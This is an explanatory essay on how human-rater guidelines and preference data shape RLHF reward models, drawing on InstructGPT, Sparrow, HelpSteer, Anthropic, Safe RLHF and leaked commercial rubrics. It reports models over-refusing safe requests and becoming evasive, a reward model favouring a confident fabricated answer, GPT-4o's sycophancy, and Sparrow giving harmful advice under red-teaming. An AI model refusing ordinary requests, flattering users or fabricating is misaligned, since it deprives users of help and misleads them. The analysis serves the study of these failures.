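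Later models offer much less to compare. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about training, found that OpenAI's papers on GPT-4 and its follow-up work don't mention how the company ranked its objectives. OpenAI intended its first Model Spec, published in 2024, partly as guidance for the people who label its data, which makes the Spec the closest public successor to the InstructGPT guide.

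### Choosing raters who already agree

Ouyang and colleagues chose their raters partly by applying a 75% agreement cutoff to two tests, one in which applicants ranked answers by overall quality and one in which they flagged sensitive text. Sensitive text meant anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political content. Applicants also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The final choice of raters was subjective. OpenAI therefore hired people partly for their ability to recognize harmful content, then told them to put helpfulness first. Raters would have applied much of that ability to the yes/no questions, which the reward model never used.

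Two results suggest that OpenAI's raters were fairly interchangeable. OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without screening them. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did, and agreed with one another slightly more often, at 77%. The researchers also split the screened raters into five groups and trained reward models on four, leaving out a different group each time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. But InstructGPT was so much better than GPT-3 that almost any rater would have preferred it, so the first comparison is little evidence about finer differences of taste.

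Stiennon and colleagues wanted their summarization raters to agree with them because raters in an earlier OpenAI project had been happy with summaries that the researchers thought poor. They put new raters through paid training that showed which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. These raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. However, leaving out data from raters with poorer agreement didn't improve the reward model's accuracy.

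Developers can also filter for agreement after collecting ratings. For *HelpSteer2*, the second of Nvidia's HelpSteer preference datasets, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected at least three ratings of every answer and dropped prompts where raters' helpfulness scores remained far apart. Together with their vendor, they discarded about half of all ratings over the whole process. Some of those ratings were surely careless, but the filter also removes answers that people judge differently for good reasons, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge when they describe their threshold as a compromise. Attributes that divide raters, such as humor or bluntness, are therefore more likely to disappear from the data than those they agree on.

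### Long lists and short lists

DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot that answers factual questions with the help of web search, is the clearest example of a long list of attributes. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, divided good behavior into 23 short rules. Four require the chatbot to make sense, stay on topic, respond to the user's question and avoid repeating itself. Seven deal with misinformation, including rules against medical, legal and financial advice. Four tell the chatbot not to pass itself off as a person, seven deal with stereotypes, insults, threats and the like, and one is a general ban on harmful statements.

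Raters worked with these rules one at a time. A rater might see the ban on financial advice, try to make Sparrow break it in conversation, and then report whether Sparrow did. The team used these reports to train a reward model to predict whether a conversation breaks a given rule. In a separate task, raters picked the reply they thought best, and the team trained other reward models on those choices.

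Glaese and colleagues are unusually open about how they chose the rules. They wrote the helpfulness rules after watching an early version of their chatbot fail. That version seldom produced harmful text unless users provoked it, so they took the harm rules from published research. Some rules cover errors that raters might otherwise let pass, such as a chatbot claiming to have a body. They left out doxing (publishing someone's private details) because they couldn't see how to write a rule for it. They state that they didn't aim for a complete list.

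Asking about each rule separately also changes who weighs an answer's qualities against each other. A rater who gives one verdict on a whole answer decides how much a small insult matters next to a useful fact. Sparrow's training formula put the scores on a common scale, added the general preference score to the average of the rule scores, and subtracted a small penalty for length. Averaging gives the rule against threats the same weight as the rule against repetition. The designers chose this weighting and the length penalty without involving raters.

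HelpSteer2's guide has fewer attributes and describes each in more detail. Raters score answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A 4 for complexity means that the answer reads like an expert's writing, and a 4 for verbosity means that it is particularly wordy, so a high score on either isn't praise. The reward model learns to predict all five scores, so a developer can decide later whether wordiness should count for or against an answer.

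Raters using this guide also mark each answer safe or unsafe. An answer is unsafe if it contains hate speech, stereotypes or curse words, or if it promotes illegal activity. But safety isn't one of the five scores that the reward model learns, so an attribute can be in the guide without being part of the reward.

Raters also learn preferences from the guide's worked examples. One yes-or-no prompt asks whether a paragraph contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets full marks for helpfulness, while a correct full sentence gets 3. In another example, a list of eczema treatments breaks off mid-word and still gets 3. Neither judgement follows from the guide's definition of helpfulness, which is how well the answer matches the spirit of the request.

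*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the next dataset in the series, returned to a single overall preference, with a written reason of one or two sentences. It added a few criteria for particular tasks. Raters of code check whether it has enough comments and follows an established style, and raters of non-English tasks mark down answers in the wrong language. The team encouraged raters to search the web but prohibited AI tools, and it required a relevant degree or work experience for science and code. These measures address the case where the instructions tell raters to judge accuracy but raters can't check it.

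Sparrow's designers tackled the same problem by showing raters the search result the chatbot had used. This helps, but a reply can seem well supported and still be wrong. In one conversation, Sparrow told a user that many people had swum 100 metres in 7.88 seconds. The search result contained that number, but it was swimming's score out of ten in a ranking of fast sports.

*Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) is at the other extreme. It is a very short guide for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, by the same Lambert who wrote the textbook on RLHF. Lambert asked raters which of two answers was more helpful, and defined helpful as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Raters also had to watch for answers that only promised to do the task, turned into an imaginary conversation, or were cut off, all common faults in chatbots of the time. Lambert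 drew partly on the public InstructGPT guidelines but left out truthfulness and harmlessness. The scale runs from 1 to 8 with no midpoint, so raters could not choose a tie.

| Guide | Attributes named | Order of priority | What raters may look up | What goes unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, final evaluation: Ouyang and colleagues | Helpful, truthful and harmless, with 13 examples | Truthful and harmless first, with an exception for low-stakes tasks | No rule in the published excerpt | Dependence on the assistant; the user's interests beyond the task |
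| Reddit summaries, training: Stiennon and colleagues | Essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision, style | Roughly in that order | The original post | Whether the post is true; harm to people it describes |
| Sparrow: Glaese and colleagues | 23 rules, plus an overall choice of the best reply | None for raters; the training formula averages the rules | Search results, shown beside the reply | Other people's privacy; advice on violence or suicide, except under the general ban |
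| HelpSteer2: Wang and colleagues | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity; safety as pass or fail | None; each has its own score | A few foreign words; raters mark answers they can't verify | Dependence; flattery |
| Hugging Face: Lambert | Helpfulness as the rater sees it, plus three faults | None | Light research, or skip the task | Accuracy, harm and nearly everything else |

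Hugging Face's raters could still reject an answer for being false or cruel, so the bottom row isn't the most extreme case of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A short guide lets raters choose most of the attributes they judge, so a reader learns less from it about what the reward model rewards.

### Attributes that most guides leave out

Glaese and colleagues tested their list of rules for gaps by having participants try to make the chatbot break the general ban on harm in any way they could, then looking for harms that none of the specific rules covered. They found at least 19 in 566 conversations. In some, the chatbot gave advice on suicide or on how to kill or poison people. In others, it failed to point a suicidal user to a helpline, or to warn a user who seemed to be the target of grooming. These harms are obvious, and any careful rater would have marked such replies down. The general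 ban had a weakness too, because participants working from it seldom thought to try for financial advice, even though their instructions listed the rule against it as an example.

Most of the published guides share other gaps, of which effects on third parties are the least clear-cut because several guides do mention other people. OpenAI's definition of harm includes other people, the environment and institutions. Sparrow's rule against insults protects people outside the conversation, and HelpSteer2's safety rating fails answers that promote harm to anyone's health. These entries mostly deal with text that is abusive, illegal or dangerous in itself. None of the examples concerns a person who loses out when the assistant does its job well, such as a neighbor who receives a skilfully written but unfair letter of complaint. OpenAI's definition could cover the neighbor, and so could its tie-breaking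 rule, which describes end users as the people the task affects most. But a rater would have to guess what happened after the user sent the letter, and OpenAI had dropped its question about potential harm because it required such guesses.

The user's long-term interest is harder to find in the guides, which cover bad advice and psychological harm but not whether the user will be better off next month. If a student asks for a finished essay, a good essay should score well under every general guide in the table, whether or not the student learns anything. Raters would struggle to judge this attribute even if a guide named it, because they see one exchange, or the last reply in a conversation, and they aren't the person who asked. Ouyang and colleagues note that a rater who has only the prompt may misread even what the user wanted at the time.

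One guide, Sparrow's, addresses dependence on the assistant with the rule "Do not build a relationship to the user". Its designers justified the rule with research suggesting that people may rely too much on systems that seem human. Participants, most of whom were trying to provoke a violation, got the chatbot to break the rule in 28% of the ratings. The rule is about emotional attachment, so it wouldn't catch an assistant that gradually takes over someone's writing or arithmetic until they can no longer do it themselves.

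Flattery isn't on any of the lists. The closest entries, in OpenAI's examples and one of HelpSteer2's checkboxes, are about false premises and apply only when the user has a fact wrong. A reply that praises a weak poem doesn't break any rule in these guides unless the rater decides the praise is misleading.

Two of the teams deliberately left out honesty. Ouyang and colleagues aimed for a helpful, honest and harmless model. An honest model would state what it believes, but they couldn't observe a model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true. Glaese and colleagues replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods didn't address honesty directly. Correctness and honesty differ when a model states something true by luck or sounds certain when it isn't.

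None of the lists includes whether an answer sounds as sure as it should. HelpSteer2 raters do record confidence, but in their own ratings. An attribute left out like this can get worse in training, as it did in Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues gave the model questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, where the right reply was "I don't know". It got 87% of them right before reinforcement learning and 65% afterwards, mainly because it had become less likely to say that it didn't know. Raters choosing the best reply may well prefer one that answers the question, and Sparrow had no rule to counter that preference.

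Finally, some attributes belong to many answers taken together, so no rater can see them. Sparrow's rules forbid a statement like "women don't make good scientists", but a model can obey that rule in every conversation and still hardly ever mention a woman when asked about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues measured this kind of bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model always gives the stereotyped answer and 0 means an even balance. After reinforcement learning, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on a test about gender and occupations. It rose from 0.05 to 0.10 on questions with too little information to answer, largely because the model guessed more often and its guesses tended to follow stereotypes. These increases are small, but they happened even though two of the rules were specifically about bias. A longer list of rules wouldn't help, because the developer would have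 to measure the pattern across many answers and correct for it some other way.

### From the guide to the choice

A guide shows what a developer asked for, which may differ from what raters judged. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters an ordered list of six attributes, but told them that there were no hard and fast rules for trading one off against another and that they would learn this through practice and feedback. The list therefore doesn't show how raters learned to weigh the attributes. Raters also had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities they would have missed after reading the post, so it probably gave clarity more influence than its place on the list suggests.

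The HelpSteer datasets provide rare evidence of how raters weighed each attribute, because raters scored overall helpfulness as well as the four other attributes. The second dataset's guide is based mainly on the first's. If the guide alone determined how much each attribute counted, the attributes' correlations with overall helpfulness should have stayed about the same.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, first HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
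|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the change to the answers. Stronger models wrote the second set, and nearly all of it was coherent, with an average coherence score of 3.6 out of 4. Coherence could no longer separate good answers from bad ones, so factual errors decided more of the ratings. The figures don't isolate this effect, because the prompts and quality checks also changed and a correlation doesn't measure how much weight raters gave an attribute. But they are consistent with the point that raters can reward an attribute only where the answers differ on it. Applying the same guide to a better model's answers can therefore produce a reward that weights the attributes differently.

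## Anthropic's split between helpfulness and harmlessness data

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked raters about helpfulness and harm separately, whereas OpenAI's raters weighed the two within a single ranking. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had raters chat with a language model that offered two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the reply the rater picked. In one task, raters asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into behaving badly (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful reply. Raters saw nearly the same screen in both tasks, so the two sets of choices make a rough natural experiment on how the question put to raters shapes the reward.

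### Two questions on one screen

Each conversation produced about four comparisons, which Anthropic gathered in three batches.

| Batch | Where the replies came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model trained to act as if it had read a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, usually writing 16 replies, of which an early reward model chose the best | 52,000 | 2,000 |
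| Online | Models already trained on raters' choices, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

Helpfulness accounts for nearly three quarters of the total. Almost all the harmlessness comparisons involve replies from the first and weakest model.

The experiment is rough because the two datasets differ in more than the question raters were asked. Raters wrote their own side of each conversation, so the datasets cover different subjects. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an outside audit of the published data, found cooking, history and holidays in the helpfulness data, and slurs and crime in the harmlessness data. The raters also differed, since Anthropic sent its priority tasks to about 30 "select" raters and gave a larger pool mostly red-teaming. Helpfulness raters steered each conversation towards better replies, while red-teamers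 steered it towards worse ones.

Bai and colleagues mostly let raters use their own intuitions about what was "helpful" or "harmless" instead of defining the terms. They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make the data as useful as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. OpenAI hired raters who agreed with its researchers, while Anthropic looked at how well its raters wrote and how varied their conversations were, guessing that good writers would also be good judges.

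The helpfulness task was less open than it sounds, because it linked to expanded instructions that named many attributes of a good reply. Anthropic asked raters to consider whether a reply was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help, or to draw out information that would help later. A good reply was polite, friendly and humble. It did not make idle chatter, invent facts or websites, or pretend to come from a person who could look something up. In one example, a user wants to introduce a new dog to the family cat, and the assistant says the pets sound cute and asks for a description. Anthropic marked this as friendly but indirect, because the assistant doesn't need a description to start helping. By that standard, answer A about the tomato plants does well because how often the user waters is relevant to the cause, and answer B's friendly remark about gardening earns little credit.

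The page also covered how confident an answer sounds, which the guides from OpenAI, DeepMind, Nvidia and Hugging Face leave out. In its examples, Anthropic marked down a made-up statistic as overconfident, and it told raters to expect more humility on important or sensitive questions.

Red-teamers got much less guidance. Their basic instruction sheet told them to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful" things, which they interpreted in very different ways. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten clusters, including racist language, theft, pranks, privacy and drugs. One cluster contained prompts that could hardly provoke harm, such as a question about whether time flows only forwards. Some raters wrote about alphabet soup and others about violent crime, and both kinds of comparison carry the same weight in training.

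### What a reward model learns from one question

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of the helpfulness and harmlessness data, varying the share of each from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Each mixture had 42,000 comparisons. They then tested every model on both kinds of comparison. Models trained on only one kind matched the raters' choices on the other far less often than the 50% expected by chance. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't give the numbers.

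A result so far below half means that the reward model had learned something relevant to the other question but had it backwards. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbor's wifi. One reply lists the steps and the other is "I can't answer that." The red-teamer picks the steps as more harmful, so the refusal is recorded as the better reply. After thousands of such records, the reward model may well give low scores to any reply that engages with the request. It would then favor a reply that dodges a question about tomato plants over a full answer, while the helpfulness rater would have picked the full answer.

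In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy ignores an unlisted attribute. Here, the comparisons count against the missing attribute, helpfulness, so the reward model penalizes it before any optimization begins. Some of that penalty is right, since nobody should get help with breaking into a network. But it should not carry over to ordinary requests, which the harmlessness data seldom contains.

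Training reward models on both datasets largely solved the problem. These models did well on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the larger the model, the less the proportions of the mix mattered. Bai and colleagues suggest that a large reward model may first work out which kind of conversation it is reading and then apply the matching standard. Another of their experiments makes this plausible. Using only a large model's internal activity, a detector that had seen no harmful examples could tell red-teaming prompts from ordinary ones. It scored about 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and about 0.94 after seeing ten harmful examples. A reward model that sorts conversations this way keeps the two standards apart, whereas the hidden-context theorem applies when a reward model can't tell which standard a rater was using.

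Since the harmlessness comparisons were fewer, the researchers also tried giving them extra weight:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harmlessness loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest reward model, with 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% for the largest, with 52 billion. Average accuracy over the two questions was higher at 2 or 3 than at 1. The designers chose λ without input from the raters, and the priority it sets appears nowhere in the instructions, as with the averaging of rules in Sparrow's formula.

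Asking raters separate questions doesn't always produce a conflict like the one Bai and colleagues found between helpfulness and harmlessness. When they mixed their data with Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of summaries, large reward models did as well on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone.

### How evasive answers won

At an earlier stage of the project, many of Anthropic's trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they might recommend therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A flat "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good harmlessness score, and it only requires a model to recognize a harmful request, which takes much less skill than helping well.

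Anthropic's researchers wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. Their data gave little guidance on how to do this, which they blame on having red-teamers pick the worse reply. Each choice still identified the better of the two replies, but the conversation continued from the harmful one. Later turns therefore mostly showed a conversation that had already gone wrong, and the data never showed what a good reply leads to. Raters looking for the more harmful reply also had little reason to distinguish a thoughtful refusal from a blunt one.

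Anthropic had practical reasons for the decision. It wanted raters to exploit the model as fully as they could, and in early trials, raters trying to provoke harm sometimes got confused and made errors when they had to pick the least harmful reply. The researchers reduced the model's evasiveness by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and advised others to collect data in which raters pick the best reply.

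Chehbouni and colleagues randomly sampled 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations that counted as the more harmless of their pair and sorted them by hand to see what the winning replies were like.

- In 11.8%, the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained the harm, as Anthropic had hoped.
- In 44.5%, the reply was harmless only because the model had failed. It produced nonsense, repeated the question or didn't understand it.
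- In 43.7%, the reply was itself harmful and won because the alternative was worse.

The auditors sorted the conversations themselves and labelled each one once, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the acceptable group would have to be several times larger to change the conclusion. A reward model can still learn something from two bad replies, since it only needs to know which was worse. But a method that trains a model to copy the winning replies would teach it to copy a bad reply whenever both were bad.

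The auditors also ran their own experiment on three small, older models that had not had extensive safety training. They trained each model to imitate the winning replies, then applied direct preference optimization. Some versions were trained on only the helpfulness data and others on all the data. The auditors tested them on XSTest, a set of prompts used to check whether a model refuses safe requests as well as unsafe ones.

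| Starting model | Unsafe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Unsafe prompts refused, all data | Safe prompts refused, helpfulness data only | Safe prompts refused, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 61% | 0.1% | 34% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44% | 0.1% | 16% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 63% | 0.1% | 26% |

The harmlessness data taught the models to refuse dangerous requests, along with many innocent ones. The auditors counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also catches replies like "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". This makes the measure less accurate, but such replies also suggest that the models had learned the failures in the replies raters preferred.

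Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. GPT-2 trained on all the data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 20% for "older" and 30% for "young". Words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the red-teaming file, and "old" and "young" more often in the helpfulness file. When the auditors removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, refusals of safe prompts fell for almost all the terms they tested. Raters had no instruction to penalize talk about minorities, and the association between minorities and refusal probably came from the subjects that red-teamers chose.

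Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's own explanation in *Constitutional AI*. They write that their raters had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests, and that the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation once a user said something objectionable. They suspect raters rewarded evasiveness because the instructions had simply asked about harm, and a reply that says nothing is hard to fault as harmful. They add that asking raters to pick the worse reply may have contributed.

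For its new comparison tests, Anthropic told raters to prefer the more thoughtful and open of two replies that were about equally harmless. The gap in harmlessness ratings between a model trained only for helpfulness and one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness was much smaller than before. Anthropic attributes this to the new instruction, which is plausible, but the raters also came from a different vendor and the underlying models had improved.

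Anthropic also replaced human raters with a language model for the harmlessness comparisons. The model compared 182,831 pairs of replies, each time following one of 16 written principles drawn at random. Under one principle, it chose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Human raters still supplied 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. The resulting assistant was rarely evasive, but when overtrained it could be too harsh or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

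With an AI judge, the written instructions come closer to being the designer's own list. The judge receives them with every comparison, and the designer can reword them and rerun the comparisons. The judge still has discretion, because how it interprets a phrase like "wise, ethical" depends on its earlier training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid choosing some set of principles, even if they remain hidden or implicit.

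### Honesty without a dataset

Anthropic wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, but it collected no separate comparisons for honesty. It treated honesty as part of helpfulness, telling raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asking them to check specific claims. It also warned them that the model had no internet access and often made up web addresses. Raters still often preferred replies with dead links. Bai and colleagues had not expected raters to do much fact-checking, but they describe a dead link as probably one of the simplest lies to debunk.

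Checking a dead link takes a few seconds, so lack of expertise doesn't explain this failure, but pay might. About 80% of the data came from Amazon Mechanical Turk raters, who were paid by the task, and Bai and colleagues note that this encouraged quicker conversations. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the same incentive in a builder who gets a bonus for finishing early and stops taking care. Bai and colleagues did not test whether pay caused the failure.

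The reward models learned a similar habit. Anthropic's researchers wrote a separate set of comparisons to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and its reward model chose the right answer 86% of the time, while people averaged 75%. The reward model was very confident in three of its errors, all of which were failures of honesty. In the worst, someone asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits that it doesn't know and suggests Google. The other claims to have searched, names a government website, and gives a fluent account with the wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors, when there are 538. The reward model strongly preferred the second. Anthropic's researchers had written that reply themselves, which made the test harder because the reward model had trained only on replies written by language models.

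However, large models became more honest by one measure, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Bai and colleagues presume that the instruction about lying contributed to this improvement. They think human feedback will work less well as errors become subtler. For example, when a user asked about the origin of the word "gaol", their model gave an answer with small mistakes that most readers would miss without a reference book.

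### Agreement between raters and researchers

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters on only about 63% of comparisons, against 77% in OpenAI's summarization project. The gap may exist because Anthropic did not define its terms or filter for agreement. The researchers also found that agreement fell as conversations became more sophisticated, so raters who took on hard subjects looked worse than those who kept to easy ones. They suspected, too, that the 320 or so comparisons they had checked were unusually hard.

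On the same sample, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Training on many people's choices can average out their individual mistakes and keep the judgments they share, which is roughly what Anthropic had hoped for. It also keeps any weakness that most raters share. If raters tend to trust a confident tone, adding similar raters won't remove that tendency.

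### Later ways of separating the two

By late 2024, researchers had cited Anthropic's paper more than 1,000 times, and people had used its comparisons to train more than 200 models. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the model of that name, describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Meta trained the safety model on its own safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness data, mixed with helpfulness data in a 90/10 proportion. It also used some safety data to train the helpfulness model. Mixing the data makes sense because a reward model does badly when trained on only one of the two kinds. The personal ideas of harm held by Anthropic's red-teamers helped shape Meta's safety scores because Meta used their data.

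Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the two questions further in *Safe RLHF*. Their raters first marked each answer safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, including privacy violation, self-harm, animal abuse and "controversial topics, politics". They then ranked the same answers independently for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Anthropic had collected the two kinds of judgment on different conversations, whereas these raters made both about the same pair of answers. A detailed reply to someone asking how to become a serial killer can therefore be ranked higher for helpfulness and lower for harmlessness.

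Raters at first had trouble understanding the artificial separation of the two qualities, so the team wrote two guides to explain it. The team also compared about 200 candidates' answers with the researchers' own and kept only 70 of the candidates. Raters then agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. Part of the disagreement in ordinary preference data may therefore come from raters who see the same strengths and faults but weigh them differently, though most of the disagreement remains after the split.

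Dai and colleagues also changed how training combines the two judgements. One reward model scores helpfulness. A second, the cost model, scores harm, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. Training then aims to

maximize average helpfulness, subject to average cost staying at or below a set limit

To keep the average cost under a limit, the algorithm multiplies the cost by a number that grows while the average is over the limit and shrinks once it is under. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. A clear explanation scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for cost, where lower is safer, and a refusal scores 0 and −4. If the developer always subtracts twice the cost from the helpfulness score, the explanation gets 5 and the refusal gets 8, so the refusal wins. With a limit of zero, both replies are already safe enough. If such replies are typical, the multiplier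 shrinks, and the explanation wins once it falls below 1. The constraint removes most of the reward for being safer than necessary, which Anthropic's early models had been earning.

Dai and colleagues also tried fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 instead of the adjustable one. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Moderate weights did better but still fell short of the adjustable version, with GPT-4 as the judge. Over three rounds, the share of harmful replies on their test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. But the limit applies to the average across prompts, so in principle a very cautious reply to one prompt can offset a harmful reply to another. The list of 14 categories also affects which replies count as unsafe. An even-handed account of a divisive political question might count as unsafe if a rater sees a risk in it.

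Not every later project has kept the questions apart. HelpSteer3, for example, returned to a single overall preference in 2025. Chehbouni and colleagues object to the split itself. About half of the 100 influential papers they surveyed mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as a drawback of making models safer. Chehbouni and colleagues think much of this trade-off comes from crude objectives and poor data, and that "harmlessness" lumps together problems, such as prejudice and leaks of private data, that need different remedies.

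### Whether two broad words make a list of two

Anthropic's instructions could be read as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy with only two attributes, helpfulness and harmlessness. They could also be read as listing no attributes, since raters can apply an undefined word to whatever they value. The evidence favors a different reading for each word.

The harmlessness question worked like a list of criteria with one entry. Raters judged only harm, and the reward model trained on their choices tended to prefer the less helpful response. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined, so raters could count many sorts of harm, from pranks to violence, but the question still didn't cover clarity, usefulness or tact.

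"Helpful" was much more open to interpretation. Raters could reward accuracy, tone, brevity or good sense with a single click, since any of these can make a reply more helpful. Trained models also wrote more positively about every racial and religious group the researchers tested, although the published guide asks only for general politeness. Their gender bias, however, closely followed that of the model they started from, as the theory predicts for an attribute that the reward doesn't depend on.

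The clearest omission from the helpfulness data is the refusal of harmful requests, even though Anthropic's expanded instructions say that the assistant should politely decline anything highly inappropriate. Raters on that task were asking for ordinary help, so few of their comparisons can have depended on this instruction, and models trained on helpfulness alone were far easier to provoke into harmful responses. A better definition of "helpful" would not have closed that gap unless raters had also made requests that call for a refusal.

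## Company rating rubrics known from leaks and reporting

Most published rater guides come from research projects, and the public knows about the guides for today's commercial products mainly through leaks. Reporters quote a few sentences from guides that can run to 200 pages, most of their sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies knows how much the ratings count in training. An attribute named in a report was very probably in the guide, but the guide may also have covered attributes that the report omits. Even so, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, counts leaked rules of this kind among the best documentation of what behavior to expect from these systems.

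### OpenAI's Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology news site 404 Media, draws on leaked instruction guides and the rating system itself to describe how hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts. The rater reads the prompt, summarizes what they think the user wants, and then rates and critiques a set of answers. Writing the summary first commits the rater to one reading of the request, so an answer that solves a different problem should lose even if it is well written. The summary and critique also record some of the rater's reasons, which a choice between two answers would not.

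One guide defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and is written in a clear, natural and "appropriately warm" style. Compared with the InstructGPT guide, this definition adds warmth and leaves out harm. In the tomato example, answer B's friendly opening could now earn credit, although the rater decides how much warmth is appropriate. A separate instruction covers harm by telling raters to escalate tasks with "potential safety concerns" or personal information. If OpenAI removes escalated tasks, few of the remaining comparisons will depend on safety, and the model will have to learn about it from other data.

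The documents also show raters training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as if it were a person. None of the five published guides compared earlier mentions flattery. OpenAI has had a strong reason to mention it since 2025, when GPT-4o became notorious for flattering users. If that is why the instruction exists, it is an example of the remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in which the designer notices an attribute getting worse and updates the proxy.

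Raters who must reward warmth and penalize sycophancy have to tell the two apart. If a user shares a weak poem, for example, a warm reply might praise the effort, while a sycophantic one would praise the poem. Project Lily's raters may be well placed to notice the difference because they read other people's conversations, so the flattery isn't aimed at them. Anthropic's raters in 2022, by contrast, judged replies to their own messages.

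Some tasks also include a summary of the user's "memories", which covers what they have used the chatbot for and sometimes where they live. From this summary, a rater might notice that someone hands all their schoolwork to the assistant, which a single exchange wouldn't reveal. But the definition of an excellent response doesn't cover this.

OpenAI told Cox that it filters personal information out of conversations before raters see them, but acknowledged that some gets through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

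### Microsoft's Copilot image edits

Two weeks later, Cox (2026), in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts*, reported on raters who judge Copilot's edits to pictures that users upload. The rater sees the user's request, the original picture and two edited versions, and picks the better edit. Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026), a summary of the 404 Media report, gives four criteria:

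- whether the edit follows the instructions
- whether it preserves the parts of the picture that should stay the same
- whether it has visible artifacts
- overall quality

The list doesn't include the interests of the person in the picture, though many users asked Copilot to sexualize photographs, for example by shortening a real woman's skirt. One rater told Cox that many of the requests were "dubiously consensual". The raters' job was to judge how well Copilot had carried out such requests, not to flag them.

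In theory, raters can make up for an omission like this by applying unwritten norms, and these raters had such norms. Several objected on an internal message board, and one who had come across a set of upskirt photos asked for an unsafe-content flag. But the comparison gave them no way to act on their objections. If both edits do what the user asked, choosing between them can't record the harm to the woman in the picture. If one edit is tamer, the first criterion favors the other, so the ratings would count against her interests, much as Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons counted against helpfulness.

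Microsoft may protect people in pictures by other means, such as filters that block a request before Copilot edits anything, but these evidently let a lot through. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company uses customer data as its terms of use describe, including to improve its products and enforce its code of conduct.

In the Copilot instructions, Microsoft also deliberately asks raters to consider qualities that its list doesn't name. It tells them to "trust your intuition" and to go with their first impression when in doubt, because human intuition catches differences in quality that are "hard to articulate". A first impression probably favors whatever stands out, such as a striking result, over the second criterion, which requires comparing each edit closely with the original.

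### Apple's guide for digital assistants

Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* gives the most detailed account of a commercial guide, a 170-page document dated January 27, 2025. Raters score each answer on instruction-following, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and satisfaction. They then compare two answers and mark one as much better, better or slightly better, or mark them the same. Satisfaction is a broad category that includes relevance, completeness, formatting, originality where it applies, and whether the assistant asks a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous.

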